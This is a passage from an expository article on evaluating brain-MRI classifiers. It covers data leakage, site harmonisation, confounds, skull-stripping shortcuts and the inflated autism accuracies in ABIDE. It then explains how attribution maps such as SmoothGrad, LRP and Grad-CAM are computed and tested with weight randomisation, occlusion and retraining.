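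Public datasets can contain duplicate images. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images in a popular brain tumour dataset had a copy in the training set, mostly mirrored or rotated. Keeping each patient's images in the same split lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Searching for identical files would miss many of these copies, so a careful check also compares flipped and rotated versions and patient identifiers.

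### Correcting for site before dividing the data

Studies that combine data from several hospitals often use software to remove differences between scanners, which is called harmonisation. The most widely used method, ComBat, estimates how much each site shifts and stretches each feature and then reverses those changes. Harmonising all participants together before cross-validation lets the test participants' data influence the correction.

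A more serious problem arises when diagnosis and site are correlated. If one hospital scanned mostly patients and another mostly controls, removing the difference between hospitals also removes much of the difference between patients and controls. Researchers often avoid this by giving ComBat the diagnoses and telling it to preserve their effect. But processing the test scans this way requires the test participants' diagnoses, which the classifier is supposed to predict.

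*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects by predicting age from MRI in four datasets sampled to cover separate age ranges. Without harmonisation, the average error was 6.2 years. Harmonising all participants together while preserving the effect of age cut the error to 3.8 years. When the correction was fitted on the training data without preserving age, the error rose to 15.9 years, because the software had removed the age signal along with the site differences. When every dataset had the same spread of ages, all the approaches had errors between 6.0 and 6.3 years.

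This probably explains why other measurements of the leak are small. Rosenblatt and colleagues found almost no effect from correcting for site on the full dataset. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a held-out site's scans, but not the diagnoses, in correcting for that site, and the AUC rose by at most 0.03. Every site in their data had scanned both patients and controls. A reader should therefore first check the number of patients and controls per site, and then whether the harmonisation used the diagnoses.

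### The spread of autism accuracies

The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) is a public collection of scans from many research centres. Many groups have used it, so their results show how much the evaluation matters.

At the high end, ElNakieb, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Connectivity Dynamics of Resting-State Functional MRI*, reported a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in patients and the accuracy in controls) of 98.8%. The reported figure for another autism classifier, audited below, was 98.2%. ElNakieb and colleagues had 884 participants and, with one of their two atlases, 6,670 pairs of regions, the same numbers as in the noise example. They describe using the diagnoses to select features before cross-validating the classifiers. They also cross-validated within the selection stage, but on the same participants. If the analysis followed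 that order, the test participants influenced the choice of features, and noise alone could account for much of the result. They published their code, so someone could check the order.

In *Reproducible comparison and interpretation of machine learning classifiers to predict autism*, Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2024) trained five types of model and evaluated them by the same standard. All five reached about 70% accuracy, including models with published accuracies of 70%, 81% and 85%. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter test, an international competition with 146 entrants. Entrants could tune their algorithms on public data but never saw the data used for the ranking.

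| Source | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElNakieb and colleagues | Five-fold cross-validation after feature selection | 98.8% balanced accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues | Cross-validation with separate training, tuning and test sets | About 70% accuracy, at best 72.2% (AUC 0.78) |
| Ubaida and colleagues | Each site held out in turn | AUC 0.63 to 0.68 for models using scans |
| Traut and colleagues | Blind test on private data | AUC 0.80 for the ten best entries combined |
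| Traut and colleagues | Further sample added after the competition | AUC 0.72 |

If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, so the blind result agrees well with that of Dong and colleagues. No result in the table makes 98.8% plausible.

Leakage can inflate accuracy, and so can chance in small samples. Dong and colleagues describe a study of 80 people that reached 79% accuracy and a similar analysis of more than 900 people that reached 60%. Ubaida and colleagues traced a balanced accuracy of 0.999 mostly to a different mistake. The pipeline they audited included two questionnaire datasets in which the autism label was defined by whether the answers added up to a certain total, and the classifier received those answers as input. Removing these datasets lowered the balanced accuracy to 0.637, and it was 0.632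 after all the corrections.

### Confounds that survive a clean split

Dividing the data correctly does not remove confounds, the best known of which is scanner site. Nieto and colleagues used simulated brain measurements in which only the site effects were related to the label, and a standard classifier still reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports that a network identified the site of real structural scans with 85% accuracy, using data from people with Parkinson's disease and healthy participants. Harmonising the brightness of the images left the accuracy at 85%.

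Head movement changes the correlations between brain regions in functional MRI. It also blurs the cortex in structural MRI, so software can measure the cortex as thinner than it is. Children and many patient groups find it harder to lie still.

Age and sex are visible in brain scans and often differ between groups. In the public data of the autism competition, women and girls made up 25% of the controls but only 14% of the autistic participants. In the private data the figures were 32% and 12%, so knowing only each participant's sex would have been enough to reach an AUC of about 0.60. Nieto and colleagues predicted sex from brain scans with an AUC of 0.97 in one experiment. Part of the 0.80 could therefore come from sex, although we can't tell from these figures whether the winning algorithms used it.

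### Skull-stripping as a shortcut

Researchers can introduce a misleading cue when they prepare the images. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied the routine removal of the skull and everything else outside the brain. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 controls, matched for age and sex, and kept each person's scans together when dividing the data.

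They trained the same small convolutional network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. Each set of four had one ordinary greyscale version and three in pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The black-and-white versions used different brightness thresholds, and a higher threshold turns more of the image black. They trained the network up to 30 times on each version, with different data splits and starting weights. The table gives the average accuracies.

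| Image | With skull | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

After the skull was removed from the scans, classifiers did almost as well with black-and-white shapes as with full scans. Layer-wise relevance propagation placed most of the relevance at the edge of the brain. The relevance maps also depended heavily on how the scans were prepared. Maps for greyscale scans with and without the skull had an average correlation of 0.13, and their top 10% of relevance overlapped by about 1%. After skull-stripping, the correlations between maps for greyscale and black-and-white scans ranged from 0.51 to 0.58.

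Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates an artificial contour that the network uses as a shortcut. Their evidence that the contour affects the map is good, but their evidence that it explains the accuracy is weaker. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains information about the disease as well as any errors the software makes in tracing it. The network also reached 78% accuracy on high-threshold images that had never been skull-stripped, and its maps for those images included the hippocampus. Some of the accuracy probably comes from real shrinkage. The experiment does not separate this shrinkage from tracing errors. Doing so would require comparing several skull-stripping programs or correcting the outlines by hand.

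A bright rim around the brain in an explanation map gives little evidence of where the disease acts. Jelitzki and colleagues rejected four schizophrenia networks, all given skull-stripped scans, for highlighting areas outside the brain. An easy precaution is to train the same classifier on the brain's silhouette alone. If it does nearly as well, researchers have little reason to think the map shows anything about the tissue inside.

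### Holding out whole sites

The most direct test for site effects is to train on all sites but one, test on the remaining site, and repeat for each site. If a classifier has learned the quirks of particular scanners, they won't improve its accuracy on a new one. The features, settings and cut-off score must also be chosen without data from the held-out site.

Ubaida and colleagues did this for 17 ABIDE sites. Their best single model, a support vector machine, had an overall AUC of 0.679, but its AUC at individual sites ranged from 0.42 to 0.90. Those two extremes are unreliable because they came from sites with only 15 and 11 participants. Pooling the predictions or holding out several sites together gives a more stable estimate. When they held out the three largest sites together, with 359 participants, the same model had an AUC of 0.738.

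Testing at a new site won't detect a confound that is present at every site. If patients everywhere move more, take medication or have their scans processed with the same skull-stripping software, the classifier can use that difference at the new site too. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the new site may have recruited younger or less severely affected patients, who are harder to classify.

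### Matching the groups

Researchers can match patients and controls on age, sex, head movement and scanning site. If the classifier remains about as accurate, those variables cannot explain most of its accuracy.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis applied this to their blood data after noticing from file names that participants had been recruited in two groups. One had 18 patients and 18 controls, and the other had 22 patients and one control. Within the balanced group, the AUC was still 0.838, so the recruitment groups did not account for the whole result. But with 36 people, the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.00. Matching usually reduces the number of participants, which makes the estimate less precise.

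Matching also works only for recorded variables. It is hardly possible for medication when nearly all patients take it and no controls do, so comparing medicated with unmedicated patients is better in that case. Matching group averages is not always enough, because the patients could include both the youngest and the oldest participants. A classifier can also still give weight to a matched variable such as age as a suppressor, using it to remove age-related variation from other features.

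### Predicting the confound from the same features

Another test is to train a second classifier on the same features to predict the confound. If the features contain no information about the scanner, for example, the diagnostic classifier cannot be using it. The test works best within one diagnostic group, since otherwise the second classifier can predict the site from signs of the disorder. Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted the recruitment group among patients only, with an AUC of 0.906, which is strong evidence that the groups differed in ways unrelated to diagnosis.

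A poor result is only partly reassuring, because a more flexible model might have succeeded. A good result shows that the information is available to the diagnostic classifier, which may or may not use it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, showed this with Alzheimer's classifiers. They trained one on data in which nearly all the patients were men and nearly all the controls were women, and another on roughly balanced data. They then tried to predict sex from each network's internal features. The AUC was 0.793 for the first and 0.756 for the second, a small difference given that sex was a strong cue to diagnosis only in the first network's training data.

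It also helps to predict the diagnosis from the confounds alone. Ubaida and colleagues gave a model only age, sex, IQ, handedness, head movement and whether the eyes were open, and it reached an AUC of 0.615, not far below the 0.679 reached using brain connectivity. This shows how much accuracy the confounds could supply, but again doesn't show how much of the connectivity model's accuracy came from them.

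A more direct approach is to look at the diagnostic classifier's scores among controls only. If controls who moved more get more patient-like scores, the classifier responds to movement or to something correlated with it.

### Comparing the maps of disease and confound

Achara and colleagues went a step further with a method named OSCAR, which tests whether a disease classifier relies on the same brain regions as a classifier of the confound. It needs three models:

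- the disease classifier under audit
- a reference classifier for the same disease, trained on data in which the confound is balanced
- a classifier that predicts the confound, here sex

For each model and each test scan, OSCAR averages the attribution map within each brain region and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank across all the scans. Two disease classifiers will naturally rank some regions alike, and so may the sex classifier, for instance because all three respond to large, high-contrast structures. OSCAR therefore asks whether the audited classifier resembles the sex classifier more than the reference explains. It does so with a partial correlation:

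(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is the audited classifier, 2 the sex classifier and 3 the reference, and each r is the correlation between two models' rankings. With invented values of r₁₂ = 0.6, r₁₃ = 0.7 and r₂₃ = 0.5, the result is 0.25/0.62, or about 0.40. A value near zero would mean the reference accounts for all of the resemblance between the first two models' rankings.

Achara and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case for Alzheimer's disease. They audited a classifier whose training data contained 174 women and 4 men among the controls, and 2 women and 140 men among the patients. The partial correlation across 95 brain regions was 0.89. It fell as they made the training data more balanced, which is good evidence that the measure responds to the shortcut. But few real studies are this unbalanced, and a weaker confound would be harder to detect.

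OSCAR cannot detect a confound that nobody recorded, and it cannot be used when the data do not allow a balanced reference, for example when one hospital scanned all the patients. It compares regions, so it cannot distinguish two classifiers that use different properties of the hippocampus. Its p-values come from shuffling the region labels, which assumes that regions are interchangeable, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, so the p-values are probably too small.

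The method also relies on attribution maps before anyone has checked that they describe the models. For the brain scans, Achara and colleagues used Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed to locate known signals in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*. A high correlation is still a good reason to retrain on balanced data, but a low one could mean that the maps missed what the classifier used.

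## Testing whether the attribution map describes the model

Once researchers have dealt with leakage and confounds, they can ask which features the classifier relies on. An attribution map only estimates this, and different attribution methods give different results, partly because they measure different things and partly because some work badly on brain images.

### How the main methods compute a map

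In these formulas, x is one person's scan, xᵢ is the value of voxel i, and f(x) is the classifier's score for "patient".

The plain gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each voxel:

∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient map shows how much the classifier's score would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. These maps are usually speckled because a deep network's gradient can differ sharply between two almost identical scans.

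SmoothGrad makes N copies of the scan, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

(1/N) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, calculated at x + noiseₖ

Slopes that depend on accidental details of the scan tend to cancel out, while consistent ones remain.

Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the voxel's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This estimates how much the voxel contributed to the score. For a linear classifier, it is the voxel's value multiplied by its weight, as in the three-region example. Rahman and colleagues warn that large input values can dominate these maps whether or not they affect the model's output.

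Slopes also mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a classifier's score is min(h, 1) + 0.2v, where h is the shortfall in the hippocampus and v the shortfall in the visual cortex. A patient with h = 3 and v = 1 scores 1.2, and the hippocampus contributes 1 of that, the most it can add. But the slope for the hippocampus is zero there, so the plain gradient and input times gradient both assign it zero. SmoothGrad does too, unless the noise is large enough to push h below 1 in some of the noisy copies.

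Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference input, the baseline b, to the actual scan:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

The attributions add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's score. In the example, with a baseline of no shortfall, the hippocampal slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the shortfall of 3 gives the correct contribution of 1.

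Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j. The basic rule gives noisy maps, so researchers usually modify it. Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 receives contributions of +6 and −2. The basic rule assigns them 6 and −2. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions and assigns 4 and 0. A third rule, which counts positive contributions twice and negative ones once, assigns 8 and −4. A paper that uses LRP therefore needs to state which rules it used. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* that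 LRP can be equivalent to input times gradient in networks with ReLU neurons (a common type) and no constant terms.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the scan to a set of small, coarse feature maps Aᵏ:

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to feature map k. The Grad-CAM map highlights places where features that raise the score are active, and software enlarges it to the size of the scan. If the network shrinks each side of a scan with 1 mm voxels 32-fold, one cell of the map covers a cube 32 mm wide, much wider than the hippocampus.

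LIME and SHAP don't use the inside of the network. They divide the scan into regions, replace some of them with a neutral value, and record the score. LIME does this many times and fits a linear model to the results:

f ≈ c + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is present and 0 if it has been replaced, and φᵢ is the region's attribution. SHAP instead adds the regions one at a time:

φᵢ = average over all orders of (score after adding region i − score before adding it)

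A region's attribution is the average change in the model's output when that region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. There are too many orders to compute them all, so software uses a sample or an approximation.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, whereas input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP estimate contributions. Maps from the two groups can therefore disagree without either being wrong. In the levelled-off example, the hippocampus supplies most of the score even though making it slightly smaller would leave the score unchanged.

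### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all need a baseline to represent the absence of a feature, and the choice of baseline can change the attribution. In the example, suppose the baseline is an average patient with h = 2 instead of a healthy person with h = 0. The score is flat from h = 2 to h = 3, so Integrated Gradients now gives the hippocampus an attribution of zero. Both attributions are correct, because the hippocampus explains why the score is higher than a healthy person's but not why it differs from the average patient's.

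For photographs, researchers often use a black image, in which every value is zero, as the baseline. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that zero is a poor choice for brain scans, where it represents non-brain tissue or a scanning artefact. Setting the hippocampus to zero makes a hole that the network never saw in training, rather than simulating a healthy or shrunken hippocampus. A black baseline also gives little attribution to any voxel that is naturally dark, because xᵢ − bᵢ is small. This includes fluid on the most common type of structural scan, even though enlarged fluid spaces are a sign of brain shrinkage.

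A value of zero may no longer represent black after preprocessing. One pipeline that Siegel and colleagues describe subtracts 232.55 from every voxel and divides by 414.41, so black background enters the network as −0.56 and an input of zero corresponds to the average brightness of the training scans.

An average of many healthy scans is usually a more meaningful baseline, because the map then concerns the difference between this person's score and a typical control's. But averaging blurs the folds of the cortex, so some of the attribution will reflect ordinary differences between a sharp scan and a blurred one. It is safest to report the baseline and repeat the analysis with a second one.

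### Opposite conclusions from one model

In a study by Siegel and colleagues, the choice of method reversed the finding. They trained a network to estimate age from brain scans, then compared its attribution maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched controls. Such networks often overestimate the age of people with neurological disease, and the researchers wanted to know whether this one responded to the effects of multiple sclerosis, particularly enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), as if they were signs of ageing.

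LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) showed the ventricles contributing more to the age estimates of patients than of controls. SmoothGrad, input times gradient and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline scan) showed them contributing less. The first set of maps would support the conclusion that the network misreads the disease as ageing, while the second would suggest that it has learned to discount the disease. Retraining the network with a different random seed gave the same split.

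The difference between sensitivity and contribution doesn't explain this, because input times gradient and DeepLIFT estimate contributions and still gave results similar to SmoothGrad's. Looking at the maps doesn't help either, since both accounts are plausible. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers needed a problem with a known answer.

### Building a target with a known location

One way to create a known answer for testing an attribution map is to add artificial lesions to scans, but then the network learns to detect something that doesn't occur in real brains. Siegel and colleagues instead left the scans unaltered and chose ten measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the left hippocampus, for the network to predict. They used data from 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

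A raw measurement won't do. Hippocampal volume goes with head size, age and the size of the ventricles, so a network could predict it fairly well without looking at the hippocampus. If the map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the method had failed or had correctly exposed what the network was doing. The researchers therefore removed the part of each measurement that the rest of the brain could predict:

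1. They collected many other regional measurements, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex, and left out any that described the target region itself.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of measurements that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The first component might be something like overall brain size.
3. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the target from the first K components, and kept only the remainder:

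corrected target = raw target − (β₀ + β₁PC₁ + … + β_K PC_K)

4. They increased K until the corrected target correlated mainly with voxels in and around its own region, which they judged by eye.

Of the voxels that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume, 11% lay inside the hippocampal mask before correction and 90% afterwards. Anyone using the method will have to find K, the number of components, themselves because the published values are inconsistent. One table lists 145 components for the hippocampus, but 99 measurements can produce at most 99.

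The researchers then checked the location by setting the target region to zero in every scan and training new networks on the altered scans. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. R² fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for hippocampal volume, from 0.88 to 0.03 for caudate volume, and to 0.00 for seven of the other eight targets. It was 0.31 for the eighth, the brain stem.

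This is good evidence that a network needs the target region, but it doesn't show that the network uses nothing else. The corrected target is a regional measurement minus a prediction from the rest of the brain, so an ideal network would measure the region and also estimate what to subtract. The rest of the brain acts as a suppressor, like region 2 in the earlier example, and a faithful map could give it some weight. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but argue that a biomedical map should prioritize the region directly related to the target.

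### Four stages and three measures

Correcting the measurements was the first of four stages. In the second, the researchers invented two diseases by combining corrected measurements. A "patient" with the first disease had a large gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, and a small caudate. A "patient" with the second had a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. The networks reached accuracies of 83% and 80%, only slightly above the 75% or so they would have reached by labeling every participant a control.

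In the third stage, networks predicted the total volume of real white matter lesions, and the researchers checked the attribution maps against software-drawn outlines of each person's lesions. In the fourth, networks predicted age. No exact correct map exists for that task, so the researchers compared the maps with regions that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing.

They scored the maps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map that falls in the right place:

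relevance mass accuracy = attribution inside the correct region / total attribution

The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the correct region ranks among the top three of 101. A random ranking would put it there about 3% of the time. The false positive rate is how often the map has a value more than 2 cm from the correct region that exceeds the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm of it.

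The false positive rate is the safest of the three measures because it allows a 20 mm margin around the region. The researchers give the margin they removed in the masking check as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the check shows only that the signal lies within 20 mm of the region, which is enough to support the false positive rate. Relevance mass accuracy allows only 2 mm, so it could lower a map's score for highlighting nearby voxels that the network used.

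### Results for Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad

The main networks were three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The table gives the results for eight of the single-region targets. The LRP column shows the range across four sets of rules.

| Target | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
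| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

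Grad-CAM usually found the caudate but almost never the hippocampus, and a researcher studying a real disorder would have no way of knowing which case applied. Taking the map from an earlier, finer layer didn't solve the problem. One layer group back, the detection rate for the hippocampus rose to 65%, but the rate for the caudate fell to 8%.

LRP often highlighted distant parts of the brain. Its false positive rates were highest for cortical thickness, but those rates are also the least certain, because after correction only 52% of the voxels that correlated with the thickness of the short insular gyrus lay inside its mask, and 60% for the postcentral gyrus. The caudate is a fairer test because 99% of its correlated voxels lay inside its mask, and LRP still produced false positives there in 29% to 59% of cases.

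Siegel and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor performance of common LRP rules: the rules may overemphasise sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles, they may discard negative contributions that matter when predicting a quantity, and extremely bright voxels may amplify the relevance passed back to them. Input times gradient, which they treat as the most basic form of LRP, performed well, so the problem seems to lie in the modified rules rather than in passing relevance backwards.

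LRP may therefore have produced some of the bright rim that Tinauer and colleagues found around skull-stripped brains, although their accuracy results don't depend on the attribution maps.

SmoothGrad did best overall. Averaged across the tasks, its relevance mass accuracy was significantly higher than that of every version of LRP and Grad-CAM, and it was the best at locating individual lesions. The pattern was the same with a second architecture, DenseNet-121. Before scoring the maps, the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions, smoothed the maps, and removed everything below the 99th percentile. That last step would largely remove a contribution spread thinly over the whole brain, as a suppressor might be. The tests therefore show that SmoothGrad's strongest highlights are in the right place, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of its map.

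The methods that performed better tend to be used less. One review that the researchers consulted counted 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its close relatives in brain imaging and five of LRP, and didn't list SmoothGrad.

The likely reason is that these methods were developed on photographs. When Siegel and colleagues ran the same software on 7,769 photographs with outlined objects, LRP and Grad-CAM scored well and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. Photographs contain large objects with sharp edges, which suit a map that is coarse or highlights edges, but a slight thinning of the cortex is neither large nor sharp-edged. The comparison is imperfect because the photograph network recognised objects instead of estimating quantities. It may also have used the background, in which case a faithful map would score lower for showing it.

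### How far these results extend

Siegel and colleagues tested two convolutional architectures on structural MRI. They didn't test functional MRI or transformers, the other main type of network for images. They trained each single-region network on about 36,600 scans. A clinical study with 200 participants may produce a much less regular network, so we can't assume that SmoothGrad would find the right region in 99% of the study's scans.

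Some evidence for functional MRI comes from McClure and colleagues, who studied networks that identify which task a person is doing. They made artificial images of three classes, each with some active spots of its own, some shared with one other class, and some common to all three. Every model classified the test images perfectly, but the maps differed widely in how well they matched the informative spots. The same happened with real scans, where a variety of models had close to ceiling accuracy.

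Adversarial training changes the model by adding a small amount of noise to each training image. The noise is chosen to change the output as much as possible, so the network has to learn to ignore such changes. This made the network's gradients more regular and improved the maps for both linear and non-linear models. Adversarial training is worth trying if a network's gradient maps are mostly speckle, but it produces a new classifier whose accuracy needs checking again.

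### Randomising the weights

A simple test for any attribution map is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Researchers compute maps for a few dozen held-out scans, then replace the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working backwards from the last layer until every layer is random. After each replacement, they recompute the maps and compare them with the originals, usually with a rank correlation. If the maps hardly change, they mostly reflect the scan, perhaps its edges, rather than what the network learned about the disorder.

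McClure and colleagues cite earlier work in which several methods, including input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, failed this test. But input times gradient did well on brain scans in the tests with known locations. A method's results on one kind of image and network are therefore a poor substitute for running the test on the classifier in question.

A comparison of attribution maps for brain scans should include only voxels inside the brain. The black background is the same in every scan and often has the same attribution, which makes any two maps look alike.

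A related test is to retrain the network on shuffled diagnoses. The network can then only memorise the participants, so its maps should differ from those of the classifier trained on the true diagnoses. This test takes longer because memorising shuffled labels often requires different training settings.

Failing the randomisation test is a good reason to reject a map, but passing is weak evidence in its favour, because a program that drew a new random pattern each time, without using the network, would also pass.

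### Occluding regions

Occlusion tests the trained classifier directly. Researchers replace one region of the scan and record how much the score changes:

effect of region r = f(x) − f(x with region r replaced)

If the map is faithful, replacing the regions it ranks highly should change the classifier's score more than replacing random regions of the same size. The sizes need to match because replacing a large region usually changes the score, whatever the map shows. Researchers can also replace regions gradually, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and compare how fast the score falls.

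The values used to replace a region raise the same problem as the baseline. Blacking out the region may change the score just because the resulting image is unusual. Replacing it with the same region from an average control, or from several individual controls in turn, is more realistic but can leave visible seams.

Replacing one region at a time can also miss regions that affect the score when either one alone is enough to produce it. Suppose the score is min(left + right, 1), where left and right are the shortfalls in the left and right hippocampus, and a patient has a shortfall of 1 on each side. Replacing either hippocampus with a healthy one leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter, but replacing both lowers it to 0. Researchers should therefore also replace pairs of matching regions and whole networks of regions that tend to change together.

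Occlusion is particularly useful when two methods disagree. In the multiple sclerosis example, researchers could replace the ventricles and surrounding tissue with those of a matched control and see how far the estimated age falls. A larger fall in patients than in people without the disease would support the LRP maps. Occlusion could also show whether LRP highlighted distant areas in the single-region tests by mistake or because they were real suppressors.

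### Removing features and retraining

One objection to occlusion is that the network never saw altered scans in training. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers therefore remove the most highly ranked features from every scan, train a new network from scratch on the altered scans, and measure how far accuracy falls compared with removing the same number of random features. A large fall is supposed to mean that the map found the important features.

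Rahman and colleagues explain that this goes wrong when features are redundant. They describe an alternative, Retain and Retrain (RAR), which keeps only the highly ranked features and checks whether accuracy stays high. To see what each test measures, suppose that regions A and B always shrink together and carry all the information about a disorder. The original classifier uses only region A and is 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

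| Regions the map highlights | Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Keep only these and retrain (RAR) | Occlude in the original classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| A and B | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B (unfaithful) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

ROAR gives the best result to the map that highlights both regions, although the classifier ignores B. It gives the faithful map the same poor result as the map that highlights only B, because the new network can always switch to the region that remains. RAR no longer penalises the faithful map, but it approves of the unfaithful one as well. Only occlusion distinguishes A from B, because only occlusion uses the original classifier. (It would also expose the second map, if the researchers occluded B separately.)

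ROAR and RAR therefore test how much information the highlighted features carry about the diagnosis. This is useful for assessing a possible biomarker, but it is a property of the data, so a good ROAR result does not prove that the attribution map is faithful to the model.

The pattern of removed features can also reveal the diagnosis. If patients' maps highlight the hippocampus and controls' maps highlight the ventricles, the new network can tell the groups apart by which region is missing. Because software has aligned the brains, researchers can avoid this by removing the same voxels from everyone, chosen from a group map of the training participants. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since accuracy varies a little between runs even when the data are the same.

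### Brain tumours: passing one test and failing another

Tumours are useful for testing attribution maps because experts can outline them. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) trained six networks to classify MRI slices as one of three tumour types or no tumour. Their test accuracies ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. For 165 test images, the study compared the attribution maps with an expert's outline of the tumour, which covered 1.6% of the image on average.

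The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. The second column is the rank correlation, for 20 images, between the original maps and those made after randomising the final classification layer and several layers before it. The third is how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour. The last is how much of the map fell inside the tumour, relative to an evenly spread map.

| Network | Correlation after randomising | Brightest point in tumour | Share in tumour, relative to chance |
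|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | −0.19 | 14% | 5.3 times |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | −0.12 | 26% | 5.8 times |
| Swin-V2-S | −0.13 | 9% | 3.4 times |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.03 | 18% | 3.7 times |
| DINOv2-L | −0.31 | 1% | 0.5 times |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.19 | 7% | 1.2 times |

All six sets of maps passed the randomisation test, yet in the best case the brightest point missed the tumour in about three images out of four. Even at 5.8 times chance, only about a tenth of the map lay inside the tumour. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which Asare tried on smaller sets of images, did no better overall, placing between 1.4 and 3.0 times as much of the map inside the tumour as expected by chance.

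A map that misses the tumour may still be faithful, because the network may not have been using the tumour. Nearly all the test images from the same source as the outlines showed patients who were also in the training data. The networks could have recognised the patient, or something about how the image was made. Tumours also push aside the tissue around them, so a network can detect one from tissue outside its outline.

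For DINOv2-L, two further results suggest that Grad-CAM is the problem. On a subset of 40 images, 42% of the network's Grad-CAM map lay in the outer tenth of the picture, but blacking out everything outside the brain across the whole test set lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. When Asare occluded small patches of the same 40 images, the patches that mattered most were inside the tumour four times as often as expected by chance, and far more often than the Grad-CAM map suggested. The network apparently used the tumours to some extent, although the Grad-CAM map didn't show this.

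The other networks are harder to judge. For ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, occlusion put less weight on the tumour than Grad-CAM did, only 1.8 times what chance would give, so the network may have relied largely on something other than the tumour.

### A recommended order of tests

Each test can rule out maps that the others would not. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort, and to run them all on data from people who were not in the training set.

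1. **Fix the method in advance.** Researchers should choose the attribution method, its settings and the baseline before seeing any maps, because it is easy to prefer whichever map looks most like the disorder. For a convolutional network and structural MRI, SmoothGrad has the best evidence behind it. A second method that estimates contributions, such as Integrated Gradients with an average healthy scan as the baseline, can reveal features whose effect has levelled off.
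2. **Randomise the weights.** This needs no retraining. If the map barely changes, the method is unsuitable for this classifier and there is no point in testing it further.
3. **Occlude the highlighted regions.** The comparison should be with random regions of the same size, using realistic replacements and including groups of related regions. This is the most important test, because it examines the classifier that the paper is about. If the highlighted regions matter no more than random ones, the map shouldn't appear as an explanation of the classifier.
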